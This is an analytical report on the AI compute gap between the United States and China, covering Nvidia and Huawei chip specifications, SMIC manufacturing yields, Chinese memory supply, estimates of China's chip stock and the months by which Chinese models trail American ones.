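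Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic dies and feed them data through thousands of tiny wires. Fast links connect each chip to others, because the largest models don't fit on one. The newest chips can also compute with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

The table compares Nvidia's B300, from 2025, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which went into use in late 2026. The B300's memory capacity comes from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), and all other figures come from Epoch AI. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second.

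| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia relative to Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2, near the size limit | 2, about 400 mm² each | about 2x the area |
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers | 13.5 petaflops | 2 petaflops | 6.75x |
| Memory | 288 GB | 144 GB | 2x |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2x |
| Link speed per chip, one way | 0.9 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | 0.9x |
| Price | about $40,000 | about $20,000 (assumed) | 2x |

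Huawei has also moved towards Nvidia's way of programming chips. Earlier Ascend chips applied each instruction to a long row of numbers, and they couldn't run software written for Nvidia's chips. The 950 adds circuits for Nvidia's style, in which programmers write instructions for thousands of parallel threads. Huawei gave up die area for these circuits even while it was making the dies smaller.

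At these prices, a dollar spent on the B300 buys 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations but the same memory bandwidth. Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. If the assumed $20,000 price rose by that much and Nvidia's price stayed the same, a dollar spent on the B300 would buy between 4 and 5 times as many operations.

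### Transistors and yields

The B300 has about twice as much logic silicon as the 950DT, which accounts for a factor of two in speed. The remaining factor of about 3.4 comes from differences such as transistor density, clock speed, power and the design of the matrix units.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the densest circuits. It uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. Its most advanced mass-produced process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits 224 million.

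The factories' processes differ in speed and efficiency as well as density. SMIC's N+3 is about as dense as TSMC's older N6 process but doesn't match the speed or efficiency of modern processes, according to Shilov's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (2026). Lee's *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (2026) describes an analysis of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3, which also found better density but a large efficiency gap.

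Yield, the share of dies that work, matters more as dies get larger. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without a defect is

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI illustrates the effect by assuming a 70% yield for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres, which implies a D of about 0.0026. The same defect rate gives the following yields for larger dies.

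| Die | Area | Working dies |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% |
| Near the size limit | 800 mm² | 12% |

Shrinking a die from 665 to 400 square millimetres would double the yield, so each wafer would produce about twice as much working silicon. That is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950. TSMC made many of the dies in the 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

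SMIC's actual yields are uncertain. Blablová and Rahman cite reports of yields below 50% on its 7-nanometre processes, compared with 90% at TSMC. The reports date from 2025 or earlier, so they may not apply to N+3.

SMIC is also short of capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) argues that this shortage limits Chinese AI chips more immediately than design skill does. The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* reports that SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, although that figure covers all its factories, including those that make much simpler chips. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told reporters that the industry expects a severe shortage in 2027 that will last until mid-2028 or later (Global Times, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

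### Short numbers, a gain that travels only partly

Training with numbers that use few bits, as DeepSeek did for V3, requires care because such numbers can represent few values. A common 4-bit format can represent only zero and seven magnitudes from 0.5 to 6, each positive or negative. In this format, 0.011, 0.02 and 0.06 would all round to zero. To avoid this, the developer can divide the group by 0.01 and store that shared scale factor alongside it. The results are 1.1, 2 and 6, which the format stores as 1, 2 and 6.

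Any developer can copy rules for choosing such groups and scale factors, but a chip calculates faster with short numbers only if it has circuits that multiply them directly. Nvidia's H100 has such circuits for 8-bit numbers, but Huawei's 910C doesn't, so using 8-bit numbers doesn't speed up its arithmetic. The table shows the effect on arithmetic and memory for an example model with 32 billion parameters.

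| | Ascend 910C | H100 | H100's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers | 0.75 petaflops | 0.99 petaflops | 1.3x |
| Peak speed with 8-bit numbers | 0.75 petaflops | 1.98 petaflops | 2.6x |
| Times a second it can read the model from memory, 16-bit | 50 | 52 | 1.0x |
| Times a second it can read the model from memory, 8-bit | 100 | 103 | 1.0x |

When a model writes an answer for one user, the chip has to read every active parameter for each new token, so halving the size of each parameter doubles the maximum speed on both chips, which leaves the H100's advantage unchanged. Training and reading long prompts depend more on arithmetic, where only the H100 gains, and the same published method doubled its advantage for that work.

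The Ascend 950 reduces this disadvantage. It reaches 1 petaflop with 8-bit numbers, half the speed of the H100. With 4-bit numbers it reaches 2 petaflops, about level with the H100, which has no 4-bit circuits. But it arrived nearly four years after the H100, when Nvidia was already selling the much faster B300.

Software developers can prepare for circuits that do not exist yet. DeepSeek said it intended the 8-bit format in its V3.1 model for the next generation of Chinese chips, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025).

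Number formats also complicate comparisons between chips. McGuire uses total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The 950 scores about a third lower on that measure than its predecessor, the 910C, and McGuire takes the decline as a possible sign of manufacturing trouble. But the 950 is about a third faster than the 910C for a developer who works with 8-bit numbers.

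### Links between chips

The comparison with the B300 makes Huawei's link speed look better than it is. The 1 TB/s figure is the rate at which each chip can send data into the network. Nvidia joins 72 chips so that all of them can exchange data at full speed simultaneously. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a much larger version of the approach it took with the CloudMatrix 384, joins up to 8,192 chips, and two distant chips may have much less capacity between them.

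The SuperPoD has 64 chips in each rack and 16 racks in each pod, and another layer of switches connects eight pods. Data that crosses the whole system passes through several shared connections, where it may have to wait. Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement fairly well because each chip can hold a few experts and the messages between them are small. Huawei doesn't publish measurements of how well the system handles other work.

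McGuire accepts that Huawei may be able to connect its chips without losing performance, but he argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that this matters little if the company can build only a few systems. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 of its 950DT chips in 2026, enough for 39 full SuperPoDs.

### CUDA and CANN

Software can change a chip's output several-fold. Epoch AI cites tests in which one rack of Nvidia chips produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another, at the same speed for each user. That is a 4.8-fold difference, compared with the 6.75-fold gap between the B300 and the 950DT.

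Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's collection of programming tools and libraries. It has been tested for more than 15 years and is closely integrated with the standard AI frameworks. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out more than a decade later. Developers often describe it as unstable and poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to its main customers to help them adapt their programs. Over 90% of the 130 notable Chinese language models in Blablová and Rahman's data from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

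According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) also report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

The effect of Huawei's software on speed is harder to determine. DeepSeek's researchers put the 910C at 60% of the H100's performance, although its peak 16-bit speed is 76% of the H100's. McGuire treats this as evidence that Ascend chips lose more of their peak speed in practice than the H100 does. Blablová and Rahman apply the 60% to the H100's theoretical peak, which puts the 910C at about 80% of its own peak, above the 70% to 75% that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, measured for the H100. Because the two readings lead to opposite conclusions about Huawei's software, the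 60% figure is weak evidence for either.

DeepSeek has since moved closer to Huawei. Its V3.2-Exp model ran on Ascend and Cambricon chips from the day of release. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* says Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. These chips would equal about 80,000 H100s on paper and account for half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

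An installation that large doesn't show that Huawei has solved the problems with training. Switching to a new chip is easier for running a finished model than for training one, and ByteDance and Tencent had planned to run models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. But Hugging Face reports that Baidu continued the training of a model on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips, and that Ant Group trained one on a mix of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips.

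Epoch AI thinks CANN could improve quickly as more developers use it. These developers would find faults for Huawei to fix and tell its designers what new models need, as American developers have long done for Nvidia. Because many Chinese developers publish their models, they may also be more willing to share technical details. This has only just begun, and Chinese companies still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

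### Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output

Epoch AI measures each company's annual output in H100-equivalents. Few reliable production figures exist for Huawei, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips Huawei's memory supply can support by assigning each source of memory to the chips that can use it.

| Chip in 2026 | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably ordinary low-power memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
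| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column is calculated from each chip's speed. Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100-equivalents from 1.5 million chips. It expects 23 million from Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6% at the limits of the estimate.

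Huawei would have to speed up to make 1.5 million chips in the year. IDC counted 572,000 in the first half, which leaves about 930,000 for the second.

Even so, Huawei has done better than some analysts expected. Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that it couldn't make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models or large-scale use. Huawei then designed the 950PR around slower memory and used the chip for reading prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic per byte of data. This shows that designers can work around part of a shortage, though chips that write answers still need HBM.

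Epoch AI also estimates how much Huawei could produce using only Chinese HBM. Relative to Nvidia's output, that amount roughly doubles, from 0.5% in 2026 to about 1% in 2028. These figures aren't comparable to the 4% estimate, which also includes the 950PR and chips with foreign HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73x | 11x |
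| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7x | 9x |
| Total computing power | about 200x | about 100x |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71x | 32x |

China's memory makers would thus close most of the gap in memory supply, but Nvidia's faster chips would cancel much of the benefit. Epoch AI assumes that memory remains the main limit on Huawei's chip production. If SMIC's capacity is the tighter limit, as Liang and Li suggest, Huawei would make even fewer chips.

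### China's memory makers

The memory forecast depends on CXMT, China's largest maker of the memory chips that go into HBM. Epoch AI expects CXMT to increase the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

CXMT is preparing limited production of HBM3E, the kind of memory Nvidia uses in the B300, although only 20% to 30% of its chips work. About 70% work at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, according to The Standard. CXMT therefore gets about 30% to 40% as many usable chips as SK Hynix from the same number produced. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation. The company is going ahead anyway because Chinese chip designers can't get enough memory elsewhere.

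Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. XMC, the other supplier in Epoch AI's model, has had a production line under construction since 2024 but hasn't confirmed any output. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 therefore looks optimistic. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but doesn't name the manufacturer, so outsiders can't rule out an unknown source.

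Huawei plans to present a new HBM design at a chip conference in 2027. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) reports that the design has a 4,096-bit connection, twice as wide as HBM4's, the newest standard. The manufacturer bonds whole wafers together, five in the main stack, before cutting them into chips. This makes it hard to keep faulty layers out of otherwise good stacks. If 90% of the chips on each wafer worked and none could be repaired, only 59% of five-layer stacks would work (0.9⁵), even with perfect bonding.

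### Huawei's plans to 2030

Epoch AI expects the on-paper gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to reach 17.5x in 2027, when Nvidia's Rubin (35 petaflops with 4-bit numbers) competes with Huawei's Ascend 950 (2 petaflops). Huawei has since moved its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to Global Times' *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*. Huawei plans to double speed with each generation, so the gap would be about 9x for most of 2027 if the 960DT arrives on time and in quantity.

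Its memory bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s would also exceed the B300's 8 TB/s, but not Rubin's 22 TB/s. Epoch AI expects the 970, which Huawei had planned for late 2028, to be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024. That would put Huawei about four years behind. If the 970 also came three quarters of a year early, the delay would be a little over three years, within the three to four years that Epoch AI expects until at least 2030.

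SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of Huawei's planned gains have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei's longer-term solution, LogicFolding, stacks logic dies. Huawei will use it first in phone chips, which are small and run cool. In the defect example, half of two-die stacks would work if the dies were phone-sized, but fewer than 2% would work if each die were 800 square millimetres.

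LogicFolding is one of the few ways China can get around the limits on printing denser circuits, because the country has experience in chip packaging and can still import many of the bonding machines. But the first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030. Nvidia will reportedly stack dies in its Feynman chips in 2028, using transistors about twice as dense as SMIC's.

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China makes 18 times as many high-bandwidth memory (HBM) wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. If Nvidia's output kept growing as quickly as Epoch AI projects for 2026 to 2028, Huawei would produce only 3% to 4% as much as Nvidia in 2030.

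### The Council on Foreign Relations comparison

McGuire reached similar conclusions for the Council on Foreign Relations nine months earlier.

| For 2026 | McGuire, middle estimate | McGuire, high estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia's chips | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's | under 3% | about 4% | under 4% |

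McGuire and Epoch AI reached their conclusions partly independently. McGuire assumed a number of Huawei chips based on public estimates, while Epoch AI calculated it from memory supplies. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025, 800,000 chips, is the number McGuire considered very aggressive. Even doubling McGuire's middle estimate for Huawei barely affects the conclusion, because Nvidia's output is so much larger.

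Both analyses start from Nvidia's output of about 4.5 million chips in 2025 and compare the companies' advertised chip speeds. Both also assume that export controls will continue to keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, so both forecasts would be wrong if a Chinese company learned to make such machines sooner than expected. Neither adjusts for Huawei's weaker software, which would make its position look worse.

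Both analyses use Huawei to represent China and Nvidia to represent the United States. Including other chipmakers would probably widen the gap. McGuire calculates that Cambricon could add 12% to Huawei's computing power, while Google's chips would add 34% to Nvidia's.

### The case that China is catching up

Nvidia has made the strongest public claims for Huawei. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. In a report to the US government that The Wire China reviewed, Nvidia wrote that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity meant Huawei could meet the world's demand for AI chips. It warned that Huawei's sales would soar if Nvidia couldn't sell in China.

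Nvidia wanted permission to sell its H200 in China, so it had a commercial reason to make Huawei look strong. Its report estimated that Huawei would sell a million chips in 2025, not far above Epoch AI's 800,000, but didn't mention how much slower they were. It also counted 2 million to 3 million chips that TSMC had made and Huawei had obtained in breach of export controls. Lennart Heim told The Wire China that Huawei would hardly have needed TSMC if it could make that many itself. He compared the stockpile with expected US production in 2025 and 2026, which was equivalent to more than 60 million 910Cs.

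Nvidia's critics also have commitments on American chip controls. McGuire helped design them, and Gregory Allen, an export control specialist who accused Nvidia of trying to scare policymakers, supports the controls.

The trend before 2026 provides a better argument. Blablová and Rahman found that, in 16-bit calculations, the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025. Memory bandwidth had grown 24% a year in Chinese chips and 13% in others. Blablová and Rahman still expected China to remain at least one generation behind because of manufacturing and software.

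Part of that improvement came from factories outside mainland China. Epoch AI cites an examination of the 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The trend is therefore good evidence of Huawei's chip design skill but weaker evidence of China's ability to make chips. Huawei's dies got smaller when it began relying more on SMIC.

Hugging Face argues that export controls gave Chinese developers and chipmakers a reason to work together, so new models and chips increasingly suit each other. Xiang Ligang, an industry analyst, goes further in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saying the gap with the leading chipmakers is no longer wide. The economist Liu Gang, in the same newspaper, acknowledges that China still lags in advanced manufacturing.

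This argument may be right over a decade or more, since an industry with guaranteed customers can survive even if it improves slowly. It is weaker for the next few years. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei would have to increase its output about 25-fold just to match what Nvidia makes in 2026.

### When hardware gains are shared

A country gets hardware gains when it can buy or make the better chips, whether or not its own designs resemble them. France designs no chip comparable to Nvidia's B300, but the French company Mistral got the full benefit of Nvidia's Blackwell generation when its order arrived. China has a chip with the same main parts as the B300 but gets only some of the benefit. Chinese companies can also rent foreign chips, but a US rule of November 2026 restricts this, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

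McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones. If both could buy the B300 and spent the same share of their money on chips, the Chinese companies would have a seventh of the compute, a lag of about 9 months when effective compute grows 12x a year. If they had to buy Huawei's Ascend 950DT instead, with 3.4 times fewer operations per dollar, the gap would be about 24-fold and the lag 15 months. Even this assumes that they could buy as many Ascends as they could afford, which Huawei's limited output doesn't yet allow.

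## What US and Chinese models have shown since 2023

Chinese developers have stayed closer to the frontier than one would expect from their supply of chips. Since 2023 their best models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, while the American lead in compute implies a lag of about a year. Both figures are rough, because no official count covers the chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad, and different tests of the same models give different lags.

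### Counting China's chips

In April 2026, two writers at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated China's compute separately and compared results only afterwards. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or rented abroad. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

Legal purchases are the best-documented part, because the sellers are public companies. They come to a little over 460,000 H100-equivalents.

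| Chip | Legal sales to China ended | Number sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Two AMD chips add another 22,000. The H20 accounts for almost half of the total, although this unit understates the chip's value for running models because the chip calculates slowly but has a lot of memory bandwidth.

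Smuggling is much harder to estimate. ChinaTalk starts from a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 but could not rule out a figure as low as 17,500 or as high as 780,000. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's compute. A mismatch in trade records is one independent clue. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China.

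The other April estimate is based on demand. ChinaTalk estimates that chatbots, business customers, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses would take about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. If chips that serve users work 55% of the time, China needs 431,000. Training adds 128,000, a figure scaled up from the chip-hours that DeepSeek published for V3, which brings the minimum to 558,000 after rounding. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China owns are in use at any moment, since many are in transit, newly installed or waiting between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

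The match with the supply count is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it depends on the 20% assumption. Assuming 10% instead doubles the answer to 5.6 million, and 30% cuts it to 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to allow for idle time twice, once through the 55% and again through the 20%. Averaged over a year, training occupies about 34,000 chips, which brings the total for training and serving to about 271,000. Dividing that total by 20% gives only 1.4 million.

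By October the Institute for Progress had a higher figure of 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews. This figure also includes domestic, legally imported, smuggled and rented chips. The institute expects 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips providing about 65% of the computing power. It expects chips rented through foreign cloud services to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, or from 22% to 32% of the total.

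A rise from 2.8 million to 4.6 million in six months would be growth of 2.7x a year, close to the official growth rate. But the two estimates use different methods, and 4.6 million is within the April range.

China's own statistics show no sign of a large hidden stock of AI chips. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports that China had 2,592 exaflops of computing power at the end of September, including 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur had projected almost the same level for 2026. If these figures refer to 16-bit speeds, they equal about 2.6 million H100s, fewer than the 3.6 million that the Institute for Progress counts, excluding rented chips.

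### From national totals to developers

Estimates of the American lead in compute range from 5x to 16x because they compare different things. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of 7 to 1. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the shares at 74% and 14%, a ratio of 5 to 1.

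The Institute for Progress finds that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. This ratio and the one between the countries can both be right if the leading American developers hold a larger share of their country's compute than the Chinese developers do of theirs. China's chips also seem to be more scattered than America's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world.

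The ratio between developers is more useful for predicting how good their models will be, and estimates for some individual training runs give a similar ratio. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴, about a sixteenth as much.

### How far behind Chinese models have been

Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and calculates how long ago the best American model was last at or below that model's score, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, then 14 months old.

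A lag measured this way grows each day until a better Chinese model comes out. In December 2025 the best Chinese models scored about 145, still below the 147 that OpenAI's o3 had reached in April, so the lag had passed eight months. Only five months earlier, a new Qwen model had reduced it to about four months.

The measure also shows only how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two differ when progress comes in jumps. Between January 2026 and a later update, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. In 2025 the frontier had taken seven months to rise 7 points, from o3 to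 Gemini 3 Pro. At that pace, a follower would need about eight months to gain 8 points, twice the measured lag.

Release dates also understate the American lead, because American companies often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the seven months to account for this, based on a personal estimate.

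### Why the tests disagree

The smallest gaps come from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage even if all the votes stayed the same.

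The difference of 39 points is more informative. Under the standard formula for such ratings, the American model should win a comparison with a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

Users would therefore prefer the Chinese model 44% of the time. They prefer GPT-5 mini to the full GPT-5 about as often, although the two are almost 6 points apart on the Epoch AI index, or about half a year of frontier progress at 2025's pace. Many of their questions are probably easy enough for both models, so votes also depend on tone and presentation.

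The ECI's benchmarks have right and wrong answers, so they reveal differences on hard problems that a casual user might not notice. But the index averages over subjects, and the gap between countries can be much smaller in one subject than in another. Chinese developers are closest to American ones in programming, where, in ChinaTalk's view, they have also learned most from American models. A developer can check code by running it, so a student model can learn from a stronger model's actions even when the reasoning behind them is hidden.

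Government evaluators tend to focus on dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro about level with closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. That result covers only cybersecurity. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding ranking, but a joint US–UK assessment found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest American models, Heffernan reports. A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the newest models have just improved sharply.

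Headlines about the gap between US and Chinese models vary more than the averages because they depend on timing. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after K3 drew worldwide attention, and it warned that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 could restore some of the US lead. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware. Artificial Analysis had also recently revised its method, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the added benchmarks, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up.

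Estimates of the lag changed less than those scores. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI report that put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, close to the average since 2023. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that evaluations over the past year consistently showed Chinese models behind. She thinks the impression that China is catching up often comes from mistaking ambitions for achievements, or resources for useful capabilities.

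### What a 16-fold compute gap should produce

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress calculated from the historical relationship between compute and capabilities that a 16-fold compute advantage should put American developers about 13 months ahead. The lag formula, L = ln R / ln g, gives the same answer if effective compute grows about 13x a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a rougher rule, that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, which would predict a longer lag for the 16-fold advantage.

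The observed lag is half as long. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did 6.5 months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The Institute attributes the difference to distillation, which it estimates recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, based on DeepSeek's experiments with R1 and other evidence.

The two numbers match the observed lag exactly, but that is weak confirmation. ChinaTalk calls the evidence for the distillation estimate useful but scarce, and notes that other estimates vary considerably. A somewhat different reading of the R1 experiments could have produced an estimate of four or nine months.

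Reversing the formula gives the size of the discrepancy without assuming a cause. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a lag of L years corresponds to an effective compute gap of g^L. With 12x annual growth, a lag of 6.5 months corresponds to a gap of 12^(6.5/12), or about 3.8x. The physical gap is 16x, so something must make up for a factor of about 4.

The answer depends on how fast effective compute grows. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 6x, effective compute grows 30x a year. The developers are then 6.3-fold apart in effective compute, which leaves a factor of only about 2.5 to explain.

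| Lag | Effective gap at 12x growth | Factor to explain | Effective gap at 30x growth | Factor to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.3 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 6.5 months | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 9 months | 6.4 | 2.5 | 12.8 | 1.2 |

These factors assume that both sides get new algorithms at the same time. If Chinese developers learn of them six months late and algorithms improve 3x a year, the starting gap is 28 instead of 16. The factor for a 6.5-month lag at 12x growth then rises from about 4 to 7.

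The formula also treats the ratio as constant. Models released in 2026 reflect the chips developers had some months earlier, and the average lag since 2023 includes years when the ratio may have been smaller.

### What could make up the difference

Distillation is the best-supported explanation. A threefold saving from distillation, in line with Epoch AI's guess, would leave a factor of only 1.4 at 12x growth. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington independently estimates that a lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The same article says Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

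Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half of their compute for methods related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024. Distillation lets a follower skip some of that compute-intensive trial and error, so it may save more compute than it did when most compute went into pre-training.

ChinaTalk argues that distillation is only part of followers' advantage. American companies pay high prices for new datasets and practice environments, but a company that waits months can often buy the same material for much less. Some followers may also steal model weights.

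Better Chinese algorithms could in principle explain the difference, but they would have to be about four times as efficient as American ones at the frontier, and the MIT comparison of developers found no clear national advantage. Comparisons between individual models can suggest a much larger Chinese advantage. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 scored only 2 points higher than Kimi K2 Thinking despite using about 120 times as much training compute (a speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP). But GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of its compute, so much of the apparent efficiency gap between Grok 4 and Kimi probably comes from inefficiency at xAI. Distillation could also make Kimi look more efficient than it is.

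Chinese developers may also have more compute than outsiders think. According to ChinaTalk, Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that six leading models from four Chinese developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those companies could only have rented or smuggled. But the top of the April range for China's compute was 4.8 million H100-equivalents, 1.7 times the central estimate. An undercount of that size would explain only part of a fourfold difference.

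The choice of ratio matters at least as much. Using the national ratio of 7 instead of 16 reduces the factor to explain at 12x growth to less than 2. The national ratio would be the right comparison if Chinese developers could use most of their country's chips, but many of those chips serve customers, sit in small clusters or belong to other companies.

Finally, benchmarks may understate how far Chinese models lag. If unreleased American models and Chinese developers' training for the tests add another two or three months, the true lag is about nine months and the factor is 2.5 at 12x growth. A threefold saving from distillation would then more than explain the difference, and Chinese developers would be slightly less efficient than American ones in other respects.

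Because these factors multiply, several small ones can explain the lag as well as one large one. An undercount of 1.5x combined with a distillation saving of 2.8x fits a 6.5-month lag as well as a fourfold saving from distillation alone does. The record since 2023 doesn't show how much each factor contributed, because Chinese developers had access to American models and rented American chips throughout.

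### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

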